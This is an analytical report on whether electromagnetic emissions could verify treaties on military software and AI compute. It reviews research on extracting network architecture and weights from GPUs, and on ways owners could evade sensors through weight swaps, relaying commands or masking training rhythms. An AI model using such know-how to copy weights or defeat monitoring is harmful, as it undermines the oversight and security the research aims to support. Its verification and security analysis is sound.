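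A drone that recognises objects or plans its own route needs a more powerful computer. Such computers usually have several cores, which are separate processors on one chip, and the radiation from the cores overlaps. In *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) found only one earlier study of side-channel monitoring on multicore systems, which treated the combined signal as a whole. They built a prototype that monitors each core separately and tested it on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small four-core computer. South Korea's Agency for Defense Development funded the work.

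Bae and colleagues ran a short test loop on one core at a time while moving a small coil over the chip at different angles. This showed them where to place a probe for each core so that it would pick up as little as possible from the others. They then removed much of the remaining interference with software. They need to map each type of chip only once, and they don't need to know anything about the monitored software if they have a reference machine that can run it.

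This study is the closest of these to Mittelsteadt's proposal because it suggests using the method to inspect missile systems, military communications equipment and drones. But the method requires probes at precise positions over the chip, so inspectors would probably have to open the machine and install the sensor inside. Mittelsteadt hoped monitoring could be mostly external.

Bae and colleagues exclude laptops, phones and other general-purpose computers, and assume that the clock frequency stays fixed. AI servers often don't meet these conditions. They run many programs, may change their clock speeds to save power, and do most of their AI work on GPUs, which none of these detectors monitored. For REMOTE, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues also assume that a machine runs only one valid application. REMOTE detected ransomware that alternated with the application on one processor, but they expected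 extending it to several valid programs to take significant effort.

Larger programs are also harder to check, because the baseline has to include everything the approved software normally does. Khan and colleagues give the example of a program with 20 nested yes-or-no decisions, which could follow 2²⁰ (1,048,576) paths. They used software testing methods to choose inputs that covered the most common paths, and they list the size of the dictionary as a limitation for large programs. A drone's software may also respond to weather, damage, lost radio contact and threats, some of which would be hard to reproduce during an inspection.

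The experiments therefore provide much stronger support for using a sensor on a simple, single-purpose controller than on a drone's main computer. They provide little evidence about AI servers, which Mittelsteadt's proposal did not cover.

### Can radiation reveal the code itself?

Mittelsteadt claims that someone who intercepts a computer's radiation can recover its functions and even its code, although he expects the code to be garbled. Researchers have tested part of this claim with side-channel disassembly, which tries to identify the instructions a processor carries out. They record the signals known instructions produce, train a program to recognise them and apply it to unfamiliar code. The earliest work, from 2010, used power consumption, and later studies added radiation.

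The technique works fairly well on simple processors. *Multimodal Instruction Disassembly with Covariate Shift Adaptation and Real-time Implementation* (Bai, Park and Forte, 2024) combined power and radiation measurements from an Arduino Uno and tested six programs. The method identified about 90% of instructions when a PC analysed the recordings afterwards, and about 80% when a miniature device did so in real time. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes similar work on other microcontrollers (small processors that control equipment), but this work relied on power consumption.

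A listener who identifies 90% of instructions is still far from having a usable copy of the program. If errors were independent, the chance of identifying 10 instructions in a row would be about 35%, and the chance for 100 in a row about 1 in 38,000. A single wrong instruction may reverse one of the program's decisions. The listener could correct some errors by observing the same code many times or by ruling out sequences that make no sense, but would also need to recover the data that the instructions used.

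Monitoring faster processors requires much better equipment. Bai and colleagues had to sample the signal at about 40 times the clock frequency to get the best accuracy, which is 640 million samples a second for a 16 MHz Arduino. At the same ratio, a 1 GHz processor would require 40 billion samples a second, and it might also run several instructions at once.

Mittelsteadt's claim is therefore partly right for simple chips, and his doubts about identifying a complex system's algorithms are reasonable. But the two findings complicate his argument about secrecy, because change detection works best on simple controllers, whose instructions are also the easiest to recover. A host state that allowed a sensor on a weapons controller would still have to worry about what else the sensor recorded.

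### Why compliant machines could cause alarms

A machine's radiation can change even if its software doesn't, for example because its chips wear. In *Experimental Investigations into the Effects of Electrical Stress on Electromagnetic Emission* (2014), Boyer, Ben Dhia and colleagues subjected a test chip to electrical stress and measured its radiation and supply voltage. They found that wear gradually changed the bursts of current the circuit drew. *Characterisation of electromagnetic compatibility drifts of nanoscale integrated circuit* (2010) had already reported "non-negligible" changes in chip emissions after tests that simulated ageing.

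These studies looked at emissions as a source of radio interference, so they don't show how often ageing would set off an alarm. The IDEA detector rescales every word, so a uniformly weaker signal would not affect it, but a change in the signal's shape could. Inspectors could record a new baseline every few months, but they would first need to confirm that the software was still the approved version.

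Temperature can shift a machine's clock frequency within hours. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues recorded an FPGA board for a day and found that its clock frequency shifted by less than one part per million when the room's thermostat switched between its working-hours and night settings. The shift did not affect their detector, which measures every peak relative to the current clock frequency. When they turned this adjustment off, the detector missed many attacks.

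Clock frequencies also differ between machines of the same model. The researchers trained the detector on one board and used it to monitor 30 boards of the same type. When the detector corrected for the frequency differences, it made no errors. Without the correction, 13 of the 30 boards set off false alarms almost every time. Inspectors could therefore use one baseline for a whole fleet, but only if the detector makes this correction. Restarting a machine can also shift its signals, and Bai and colleagues had to adjust their system for this.

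Nearby transmitters, such as the power lines and radar jammers Mittelsteadt mentions, are harder to plan for because military machines move. REMOTE records the surrounding signals while the monitored machine is idle and ignores those frequencies later. This worked with a switched-on display 15 cm behind the board, but a drone would keep coming near transmitters that were absent during training. The method also assumes that no identical device is nearby, which may not hold in a hangar full of the same drones. A probe very close to the chip would reduce both problems.

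Strong noise can make a detector little better than guessing. When Khan and colleagues added artificial noise to their recordings, the AUC fell from 99.6% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB to 95.2% at 10 dB and 67.4% at 5 dB.

Alarms can also come from legitimate software activity. A security patch or a new navigation feature changes the code, and unusual sensor readings may make approved code take a path that the baseline does not include. Mittelsteadt adds that AI models may process highly varied data or change as they learn. Khan and colleagues trained their detector on many inputs that made each program take different paths, so that the dictionary covered more of its normal behaviour. However, a detector that accepts more variation may also accept a forbidden change.

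### How many false alarms would inspectors face?

A false-alarm rate that sounds very low can still produce many alarms when sensors check many machines often. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 machines and a sensor checks each of them once an hour. The number of checks in a year is

1,000 × 24 × 365 = 8,760,000

If one check in 100,000 produces a false alarm, inspectors will receive about 88 false alarms a year. If one owner secretly alters a machine that year and the sensor catches it, about 1 alarm in 89 will be real.

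The published detectors have not demonstrated a rate this low. The table applies their measured rates to the same 1,000 machines and treats one test run as one check.

| False alarms per check | Source of the rate | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Assumed for the example | 88 |
| 0.3% | Syringe pump, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues | 26,280 |
| Up to 1% | Small code changes in two programs, Khan and colleagues | Up to 87,600 |
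| Up to 12% | Small code changes in a third program, Khan and colleagues | Up to about 1.05 million |

A rate of 0.3% would mean 72 false alarms a day. The real rate for a well-designed sensor could be lower, since the researchers were not trying to meet a treaty's requirements. But they would need about 300,000 clean runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, and their largest tests had 1,000. Continuous monitoring would be even more demanding, because REMOTE examines a new piece of signal 4,000 times a second.

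Repeating a check before calling the inspectors could help. If false alarms occurred independently, requiring two in a row would reduce the 26,280 alarms to about 79. This works when the cause is brief interference, but not when the cause persists. An aged chip or an unusual clock frequency would make the second check fail too, as happened on the 13 boards.

Mittelsteadt writes that "half measures are acceptable" in verification. A sensor is useful if its alarm leads inspectors to look more closely, even when the alarm doesn't prove that someone manipulated the system. A government may also hesitate to cheat if it cannot predict whether an alarm will expose it.

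This answer is persuasive if alarms are rare and easy to follow up. With 88 alarms a year, inspectors could ask the owner for an explanation, compare the software's hash with the approved one, and visit only if doubts remained. With 26,000, they would probably start to ignore the alarms, and an owner who had broken the rules could plausibly blame a false alarm. The host state would also have to accept some visits that found nothing. All this assumes the owner is not deliberately trying to fool the sensor.

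### When a change is not a violation

Even a perfect sensor would not show whether the owner had broken the treaty, because most software changes on a military machine would be unrelated to it. For example, if engineers fixed a fault in a drone's fuel gauge, the sensor would correctly detect a change, but the drone would still comply.

Treaty negotiators could narrow this gap by requiring owners to announce every update. An unannounced change would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. After each announced update, inspectors would have to approve the new software and record a new baseline. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues similarly warn that users of their detector must confirm by some other method that a device is clean before using it to update the reference. Machines that are updated frequently could require almost constant inspections.

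An owner could also break the rule without changing the software on the monitored machine. Suppose a drone fires only when it receives a command from a human operator at a ground station. If the owner lets an AI system at the ground station send the same command, the drone's processor will do what it did before, so the sensor will not raise an alarm. Inspectors would have to check the whole chain of command, including equipment far from the drone.

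Replacing an AI model is an even more direct way around the sensor. A neural network's weights are usually stored in a separate file from the program that runs it. If inspectors approved a drone that uses a network to recognise safe landing sites, the owner could keep the program and load new weights that make the network recognise people as targets. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the processor performs a million multiplications per image with either set of weights, so the instructions and their timing could stay almost the same.

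The detectors respond mainly to which instructions run, in what order and for how long. REMOTE could detect a change in a syringe pump's dose, even though only the data had changed, because a larger dose takes longer to dispense. It could not detect the change if the difference in time was shorter than its measuring window or if the correct dose was unknown. New weights for a network of the same size may not measurably change how long it takes to run. A network with more layers would be easier to detect because it would take longer to run.

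A more sensitive sensor might detect the small differences in radiation that different weights produce. But it would also come closer to being able to extract the weights, and Mittelsteadt's case for the sensor depends on it being unable to expose such secrets. It might also raise more false alarms, because the camera images that the network processes affect the sensor's readings too.

A hash would suit this case better if it covered the weights file as well as the program. Replacing the weights would change the hash, and the inspectors would not need to see them. But the hash would not show what the new model did. It would change whether the owner had retrained the model to recognise landing sites in snow or replaced it with one trained to select targets, so the inspectors would have to test the new model or examine how the owner had trained it.

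## What has been learned from the radiation of AI chips?

Researchers have recovered the structure of neural networks from the radiation of consumer GPUs several metres away. Weights have proved much harder to recover, and researchers have done so only for small parts of networks, usually with a probe directly above the chip. Most of this work comes from computer security, where researchers act as a thief trying to copy a company's model. The results also matter for verification, because a monitor would receive the same signals as a thief.

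A neural network passes data through a series of layers. In most layers, the chip multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds up the results. The network's architecture is the number, type, size and order of these layers. The architecture causes large and fairly slow changes in the radiation because it determines how long the chip spends on each layer and how heavily the chip uses its memory. The weights affect the radiation much less.

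### Structure from close range

The earliest experiments used microcontrollers. In *CSI NN* (2019), Lejla Batina and colleagues recovered the structure and weights of small networks from electromagnetic measurements, and Horvath and colleagues credit them with introducing this kind of weight extraction. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues note that the networks studied on such small chips had fewer than 20 layers, and that the signals were so weak that researchers needed expensive equipment and sometimes had to open the chip's package.

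Maia and colleagues studied GPUs, which draw much larger currents. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable. The sensor picked up the magnetic field of the supply current, so the experiment was close to a power measurement.

A GPU finishes one step of a network before it starts the next, and its current drops sharply in between. The researchers used these drops to divide the recording into steps, then identified each step from the shape of its signal with a classifier they had trained on the same type of GPU. One recording of a network answering a single query was enough to reconstruct the network's full structure, even for ResNet101, an image-recognition network with about 100 layers. The researchers needed to know the query's size but not its contents. The query also had to keep enough of the GPU busy, which for typical image networks meant submitting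 64 to 96 images at once.

The signal depended on the kind of operation the GPU performed, not on the values it calculated. The sensor could therefore distinguish networks with different structures but would have missed a change of weights. *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU* (2024) applied a similar idea to radiation from the chip itself. It analysed 15 well-known image networks running on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots and cameras.

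### Structure from across a room

In 2022, Liang, Zhan and colleagues showed in *CLAIRVOYANCE* that an antenna could pick up some of this information without any access to the machine. They tuned a software-defined radio to 1,700 MHz, where the memory of an Nvidia RTX 2080 gaming card radiated strongly, and placed the antenna 2 m away. In one test, a 16 cm drywall partition stood between the antenna and the card. They measured the deliberate shifts in the memory clock's frequency and removed their effect from the recording.

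Liang and colleagues could recognise most of the layers of two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, by eye. The length of a signal gave a clue to the layer's size. In one set of measurements, doubling a layer's filters from 64 to 128 lengthened its signal from about 27,500 samples to 52,800. However, some layers of different shapes took almost the same time, and very short layers were hard to tell apart. The method also failed when the GPU processed only a few tiny images. Liang and colleagues call the results preliminary and say the method cannot recover a network's weights.

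In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues automated the process and tested it much more thoroughly. Their system, ModelSpy, uses an antenna and radio that fit in a backpack. They tested it on five consumer GPUs from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series. They tuned the radio to 5 GHz because the GPUs' signals extended to this frequency and nearby Wi-Fi networks did not use it. Recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

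ModelSpy needs many labelled examples to learn how different layers affect the signal. Xiao and colleagues collected most of these examples from software that logs a GPU's memory activity, since memory traffic causes much of the variation in the radiation. They trained the system on logs from 2,300 networks, adjusted it with radiation recordings from another 260, and tested it on 260 networks that were in neither set. It identified the type of layer correctly for 97.6% of the moments in the recordings and correctly estimated 94.0% of the layers' settings, such as filter sizes.

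These figures make the reconstruction look more exact than it was. The first is measured over moments in time, so long layers contribute more than short ones, which are harder to identify. When Xiao and colleagues compared whole sequences of layers, correcting the average reconstruction required changes equal to about 14% of the true number of layers, and 20% for ResNet-101. Even so, when the researchers trained four of the reconstructed structures on the same images as the originals, each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. They had to train these copies from scratch because ModelSpy had not recovered any weights.

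The abstract gives the accuracy figures alongside a working distance of up to 6 m, but the antenna was normally 1 m from the computer. In a separate test on one GPU, the system identified layers with 86.7% accuracy at 5 m but only 42.3% at 7 m. A concrete wall between the antenna and the computer lowered the share of moments identified correctly only slightly, from 97.1% to 96.1%. A busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer reduced accuracy to 88.4%.

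The system made more errors on unfamiliar hardware and software. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of GPUs and tested it on the other, its average accuracy in identifying layers fell to 70.5%. It fell to 66.9% when they trained it on networks running in PyTorch, a common AI software library, and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow, another. Training on both libraries restored the accuracy. An inspector with the host state's consent could make reference recordings on the same chips and software, but a covert listener would have to guess what the other side was using.

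Each test used a single GPU performing *inference*, which means running an already trained model. Large language models often run across several GPUs, so the GPUs' signals overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals, but leave this to future work.

### Weights from a probe above the chip

Researchers recover a weight much as they would recover an encryption key from a smart card, by testing every possible value. For each candidate, they use known inputs to predict how many bits the chip would change, then rank the candidates by how well the predictions match the recorded signal. If the true weight comes first, it has rank 0 and the researchers have recovered it. A rank of 10 means that ten wrong values fit the recordings better.

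In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used this approach to recover weights from image networks on Nvidia Jetson computers. They placed a probe near the GPU and recorded about 15 million traces over ten days. The conditions were very favourable to the attacker. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the attacker must have physical access to the device, know the network's structure in advance and be able to choose its inputs.

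*Kraken*, a 2026 study by Horvath and colleagues, used fewer traces than *BarraCUDA* and a more realistic target. It targeted Tensor Cores, the special circuits inside Nvidia GPUs that perform most of the multiplications in modern AI software, instead of the general-purpose circuits that *BarraCUDA* had targeted. Tensor Cores carry out more calculations at once, so the signal from any one calculation is harder to isolate.

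The researchers tested a Jetson Orin Nano, which leaves the back of its silicon chip exposed, and held a small magnetic probe over the GPU. The chip ran a two-layer image network. The first layer had 32 filters of nine weights each, and the researchers recovered all 288 weights. The paper gives two figures for the average number of traces this took, 300,000 and 100,000. The best case took about 10,000.

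Two changes made the attack more efficient than *BarraCUDA*. Horvath and colleagues predicted the combined effect of the 32 calculations that a GPU runs as a group, instead of treating all but one as noise. They also combined signals within a single trace that depend on the same weight. A trace contains several such signals because a filter slides across an image, multiplying the same nine weights by different parts of it. Combining three signals gave the best result.

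The researchers also simplified the problem by choosing the inputs. In this network, each result they could observe depended on four weights. By setting three of the four inputs to zero, they made it depend on only one. Each weight was an 8-bit number, so they had 256 candidates to test. Without control of the inputs, they would have had to test about 4.3 billion (256⁴) combinations of four weights. They thought this would probably take more traces too.

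### A language model from a metre away

For the second part of the study, Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 gaming card without modifying the card's electronics. They placed an antenna 25 cm from the chip with the computer's glass panel removed, or 100 cm away with glass in between.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token left a visible block of activity in the recordings. The researchers could count the tokens in answers of one to five tokens. The blocks were longer when the model processed more queries at once. A statistical test on 50,000 traces showed that details of the signal also depended on the input. *Guess My Weight* (2026) notes that earlier studies had also learned about networks' inputs from power and electromagnetic measurements.

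Horvath and colleagues then tested whether the radiation depended on the weights. They recorded it many times with one weight fixed and many times with that weight set to random values. After 300,000 traces, the two groups differed at several moments by more than chance would explain. In these runs, the GPU processed 32 or 128 copies of the same input at once, which probably made the effect easier to detect than it would be with varied inputs.

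Finally, they tried to recover three weights, one from each of three weight tables in the model's first layer. This time, the antenna was 100 cm away, behind glass. They recorded 4,000 inputs 500 times each, making 2 million traces. Each result the GPU stored depended on eight weights, and the researchers assumed they already knew the first seven. They also knew that weights in this layer fell within a limited range, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth.

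The correct values for the three weights ranked first, fifth and twelfth among the candidates. Random guessing would have given an average rank of about 2,550, so the radiation clearly contained information about the weights. But an attacker who chose the top-ranked value each time would have been wrong about two of the three. The paper presents these weights as examples, so they don't show how often the method would succeed.

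A real attacker would face a much larger search. Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker who did not know the other weights in a sum might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations to recover one weight. This estimate assumes that the attacker can hold part of the calculation constant, which is difficult with a language model because it converts every token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer. The researchers conclude that exploiting the leakage from a distance "is not yet practical".

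### Why detecting a leak is easier than reading weights

The test with fixed and random weights only asks whether the signal depends on a weight at all. Researchers usually answer this with a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the difference that noise alone would be likely to produce:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average signals of the two groups at one moment in the recording, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how widely the individual traces vary, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. The larger t is, the less likely the difference arose by chance.

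With enough traces, the test can detect a very small effect. Suppose a change in one weight shifts the average signal by 2% of the noise's standard deviation. With 1,500 traces in each group, t is about 0.5, which is too small to distinguish from noise. With 150,000 in each group, the averages are ten times more precise and t is about 5.5, which would rarely happen by chance even in a recording with thousands of moments.

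To read the weight, an attacker must work out which of thousands of values produced the signal. Many of these values have nearly the same effect, so their signals differ much less than those of a fixed and a random weight. The attacker also needs an accurate model of how the chip does the calculation, and in practice has to recover the other weights in the same sum. In the leakage test, the researchers could change the weight themselves, which an attacker outside the building couldn't do. A report that a chip "leaks weights" may therefore mean only that its radiation changes measurably when a weight changes.

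### From 288 weights to billions

Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, has about 3.5 million times as many weights as the layer that Horvath and colleagues recovered. Leading models may have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The number of traces needed would not necessarily grow in proportion, because one recording contains signals from many weights. But the attacker would have to do a separate calculation for every weight, and errors in one layer could affect the recovery of the next.

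*Kraken* attributed the difficulty of extracting a full model largely to the computing power required. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Kraken*, identified more basic problems. The study simulated an attacker with an unrealistic, noise-free view of how many bits changed at each step. The table gives the number of traces this attacker needed to recover an encryption key or to build a copy of a network that matched the original's accuracy, even if some weights were wrong.

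| Target | Layers to recover | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard encryption method | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces grew exponentially with the number of layers, but the total number of weights seemed to matter little. Qaiss and colleagues found two main reasons why networks are harder to read than encryption keys.

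Computers round the results of calculations with fractions. In the common 16-bit format, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125, so adding a product of 0.001 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8. Two different weights can therefore leave exactly the same total, and even a perfect measurement of that total cannot then distinguish them.

The other reason is that a network discards information as it works. An encryption method scrambles data so that each step looks random, which gives an attacker a wide range of values to compare. An image network gradually reduces a picture to a few features, so its deeper layers receive less varied inputs, many of them zero. A weight that is always multiplied by zero does not affect the calculation, so it leaves no trace in the signal.

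Realistic noise made the results much worse. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in the *BarraCUDA* measurements by reproducing that experiment in simulation with 12.24 million traces. Like the original, the simulation used a network with random weights and assumed that the attacker knew all earlier weights when recovering the next one. The simulated attack recovered about 86% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76% of the 288 in the second. When they switched to a trained network and made the attacker rely on the weights already recovered, the figures fell to 34% and less than 2%.

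Qaiss and colleagues conclude that their techniques are unlikely to work on large modern models, and that better equipment and more traces probably won't be enough without new methods. But networks that use whole numbers, like the one on the Jetson Orin Nano, may be easier to read than the networks they simulated, which use fractions. An attacker may also benefit from a partial copy. When the researchers kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, they needed much less training data to match the original network.

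Some targets are also smaller than a full model. Developers often adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so an attacker who has the public model would need only the new weights. This could make an attack with a close probe more realistic, but Horvath and colleagues did not extract a set of LoRA weights.

### Which treaty rules could these results help to check?

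The simplest use would be to check an operator's records, such as a data centre's report that a group of chips was idle or answered only a certain number of queries. The token counts from the RTX 4090 suggest that radiation could reveal a false report, at least for one chip running one model. But the test covered only very short answers, and a busy server might process queries of different lengths together.

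To enforce a ban on unreported training runs, a monitor would have to distinguish training from inference. The experiments on structure and weights all recorded inference. In training, after the model produces an answer, the chip also works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, then updates the weights. These extra steps should leave a recognisable pattern, and there is some evidence from a data-centre chip that they do. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on one Nvidia H200, using five-second recordings. But they clamped their probe around the chip's power cable, so it measured current rather than radiation at a distance. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from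 GPU Supply Current* (2026) also rely on power or current.

An antenna might be able to pick up the same pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update was the most distinctive part of training, and they expect its speed to depend mainly on memory traffic, which also modulated the gaming cards' radiation. They also cite MagTracer, a 2023 system that detects secret cryptocurrency mining on GPUs from magnetic signals. But the gaming cards' memory chips are separate from the processor on the circuit board, while the H200's memory is in the same package as its processor, and the shorter connections may radiate less. Xiao and colleagues' results also show that a method can lose much of its accuracy even between two generations of gaming cards.

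Radiation could be used to partly verify a rule that permits only approved models. If an operator replaced an approved model with a larger one, or one with different types of layers, the radiation would probably reveal it. The monitor's task would also be easier than ModelSpy's, because it would only have to compare a recording with one of the approved model, not reconstruct an unknown structure. The 14% average error in ModelSpy's layer sequences therefore doesn't show how well such a comparison would work.

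Inspectors cannot tell from a network's structure whether its owner has kept the network but loaded new weights, the substitution that worried them in the drone example. They might be able to detect this with the leakage test, without recovering any weights. They would record the approved model while it processed an agreed set of inputs, repeat the test later and look for a statistical difference. Horvath and colleagues detected a change to a single weight, and retraining a model normally changes many, so a monitor might need fewer than 300,000 traces. Recording 300,000 at the *BarraCUDA* rate of about 17 a second would take nearly five hours.

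These experiments did not test such a check. Like the sensors on circuit boards, it could raise false alarms, because with enough traces a t-test will detect even the effect of moving the antenna a few millimetres. Inspectors could reduce this risk by running a trusted copy of the approved model on the same chip during the same visit, alternating it with the operator's model. The host state would have to let them load the copy, keep other work off the machine for several hours, and be sure the recordings could not be used to extract the weights.

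## Could a data centre be monitored from outside?

A listener outside the fence might be able to tell that an unshielded data centre is busy, and perhaps that its chips are working in step, but almost certainly not what any one chip is doing. Distance weakens a single chip's signal, thousands of other chips drown it out, and a good metal enclosure blocks nearly all of it. Because this kind of listening doesn't need the host state's consent, the state doesn't have to make it easy.

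### The longest documented ranges

The table lists some of the longest distances at which people have read emanations through the air. It leaves out van Eck's figure of 1 km, which was an estimate.

| Device | Distance | What the listener recovered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friden Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter | Up to 3,200 feet (975 m) | Readable text | Early US government field tests |
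| Computer display | About 50 m | The picture on the screen | Open measuring site, no metal case (van Eck) |
| Laptop display | 10 m | Text | Three plasterboard walls, 12 frames averaged (Kuhn) |
| Gaming GPU | 5 m | Layer types, with 86.7% accuracy | One GPU running a network (Xiao and colleagues) |
| Gaming GPU | 1 m | Partial information about three weights | Glass in between, 2 million traces, neighbouring weights known (Horvath and colleagues) |

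The longest range comes from an electromechanical machine that handled one character at a time and was among the strongest emitters the US government had tested. The AI results come from much shorter distances and deteriorate quickly as distance grows. Xiao and colleagues' system, ModelSpy, lost about half its accuracy between 5 m and 7 m. In open space, that extra distance weakens a signal by only about 3 dB, so the system had almost no margin left. Moving the antenna from 7 m to a fence 100 m away would weaken the signal by another 23 dB.

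### What distance does to the signal

A simple example shows how little a distant listener could learn from one chip. Suppose the receiver accepts a 2 MHz band, as in the experiment by Horvath and colleagues, and the chip's signal is as strong as the noise 1 m away. This signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1 is assumed, not measured. It would probably be higher for coarse activity, such as the start of a new token, and much lower for the effect of a single weight. The example also assumes open space, with the same small antenna and the same amount of noise at every distance.

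In the far field, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. At d metres the SNR is therefore 1/d², and the Shannon-Hartley limit becomes

C = 2,000,000 × log₂(1 + 1/d²)

| Distance | Loss compared with 1 m | Most that one chip's signal could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 dB | 2 million bits per second |
| 10 m | 20 dB | 28,700 bits per second |
| 100 m | 40 dB | 290 bits per second |
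| 1 km | 60 dB | 3 bits per second |
| 500 km, a low satellite orbit | 114 dB | 1 bit per day |

In principle, 290 bits per second is plenty for answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether the chip is working, but far too little for copying a large model. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each contains 560 billion bits, which would take about 60 years to receive even if every bit were useful. Receiving a wider band would not help if the extra band contained only noise. As MIRI notes, when the signal is this weak, the limit depends only on the signal's total power and the noise power per hertz.

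At the GPU's clock frequency, a dish 3 m across could gather roughly 30 dB more signal than a small antenna, which would raise the limit at 100 m to about 275,000 bits per second. However, such a dish would be hard to hide outside a guarded site. Horvath and colleagues expected that an attack from further away would probably need a specialised antenna. Even within a room, they got better results from 1 million traces at 25 cm than from 2 million at 100 cm through glass.

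### One chip among thousands

The example so far has only one chip in it. A large AI data centre has tens of thousands, many of them the same model running at the same nominal clock frequency. Suppose 10,000 similar chips do unrelated work and the receiver picks them all up equally well. The signal from one chip then competes with 9,999 others:

10 log₁₀(1/9,999) ≈ −40 dB

This happens to equal the loss from moving 100 m away, so crowding alone would also limit the listener to about 290 bits per second. But a bigger dish or a closer position would not overcome crowding, because both strengthen the other chips' signals too. At 100 m, the other chips together would add about as much noise as the receiver already had, halving the limit to around 145 bits per second.

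The receiver would pick up signals from chips near the outer wall more strongly than from the rest. The listener could try to separate the signals by direction. Two racks 1 m apart differ in direction by about 0.6 degrees when seen from 100 m away. Distinguishing them at a wavelength of 12 cm would require an antenna, or a row of linked antennas, about 12 m wide. Even then, one rack may contain dozens of chips, signals from racks further back in the same direction would overlap, and reflections from metal in the hall would blur the result.

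Van Eck could pick out one terminal in a roomful by its frequency. Small differences between clocks might also distinguish chips, but the chips' signals would overlap. If the clocks were accurate to within 20 parts per million, 10,000 of them would fall within about 100 kHz of each other, or 10 Hz apart on average. Someone who listened for long enough could perhaps separate perfectly steady tones that close together. However, the information is in the changes to each tone, and a chip's activity spreads those changes over thousands of hertz or more, across the signals of hundreds of other chips.

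### When all the chips work in step

This calculation treats the other chips as noise, which is wrong if they are all doing the same thing at the same time. To train a large model, operators usually divide each batch of data among thousands of chips. The chips process their shares, exchange the results, update the weights and start again. Their activity rises and falls together, so a listener could try to detect training from the rhythm of the whole building rather than from individual chips.

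Suppose the radio power received from each chip varies as p[1 + m cos(2πgt)], where p is the average power, g is how often the training step repeats and m is how far the power swings around its average. If N chips keep the same rhythm, their combined power is

P(t) = Np[1 + m cos(2πgt)]

When N chips run in step, the swing is still a fraction m of the total. If they followed the same cycle but started at random times, most of the swings would cancel, leaving a fraction of about m/√N. With 10,000 chips, the swing is therefore about 100 times larger when they run in step. The chips only have to start each step at about the same time, and their radio waves do not have to match. For a step that lasts a second, a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters.

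Having many chips in one building then helps the listener, because ten thousand chips emit 40 dB more power than one, which cancels the 40 dB lost over 100 m. In the example, the building's combined signal would be as strong at 100 m as a single chip's at 1 m, and a large swing would show up within a few cycles.

No public study appears to have measured such a rhythm from outside a building. Horvath and colleagues detected the rhythm of token generation, but only from one gaming card in a laboratory, and the other GPU experiments also recorded one chip at a time. It is therefore unknown how large the swing would be at radio frequencies, how much of it would get through an ordinary data centre's walls and metal racks, and whether it would stand out from the signals of nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi.

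A rhythm would also be incomplete evidence. It might show that thousands of chips were working on one job, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that they were answering separate queries from users. But large scientific simulations also make many processors work in step. An operator could also weaken the rhythm by giving the chips dummy work during the pauses. There is an innocent reason to do this, because sudden swings in demand strain power equipment.

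### What shielding standards require

Shielding is a more serious obstacle than distance or crowding. Discussions of TEMPEST often mention a requirement of 100 dB of attenuation, which lets out only one ten-billionth of the signal's power. The figure goes back to the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), also called NSA 94-106. The sentence people often quote requires at least 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz for the "power isolation system", the devices that stop signals from escaping along power lines. The specification sets the requirements for the enclosure itself in a separate graph.

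For radio frequencies, 100 dB is still a fair figure for the enclosure. The *In Compliance Magazine* article *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* puts the requirement at up to 100 dB at 10 GHz, and MIRI cites tests in which some enclosures reached 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. The protection is much weaker against slowly changing magnetic fields. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's datasheet for a product sold for NSA 94-106 applications, lists 100 dB or more for radio waves up to 40 GHz, but for magnetic fields its figures fall from 100 dB at 100 kHz to 56 dB at 14 kHz and 20 dB at 1 kHz.

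At high frequencies, signals usually escape from a shielded enclosure through its doors, seams, air vents and cables rather than through the metal itself. By MIRI's figures, 1 mm of mild steel should weaken an 800 MHz signal by more than 1,200 dB, but real enclosures fall far short of this because of these leaks. The NSA specification therefore requires testers to check around the entire door frame, at every accessible joint, duct and filter, and at least once for every 180 square feet (17 m²) of surface. The worst reading counts as the attenuation of the whole enclosure. The enclosure must keep its rating for five years without major maintenance.

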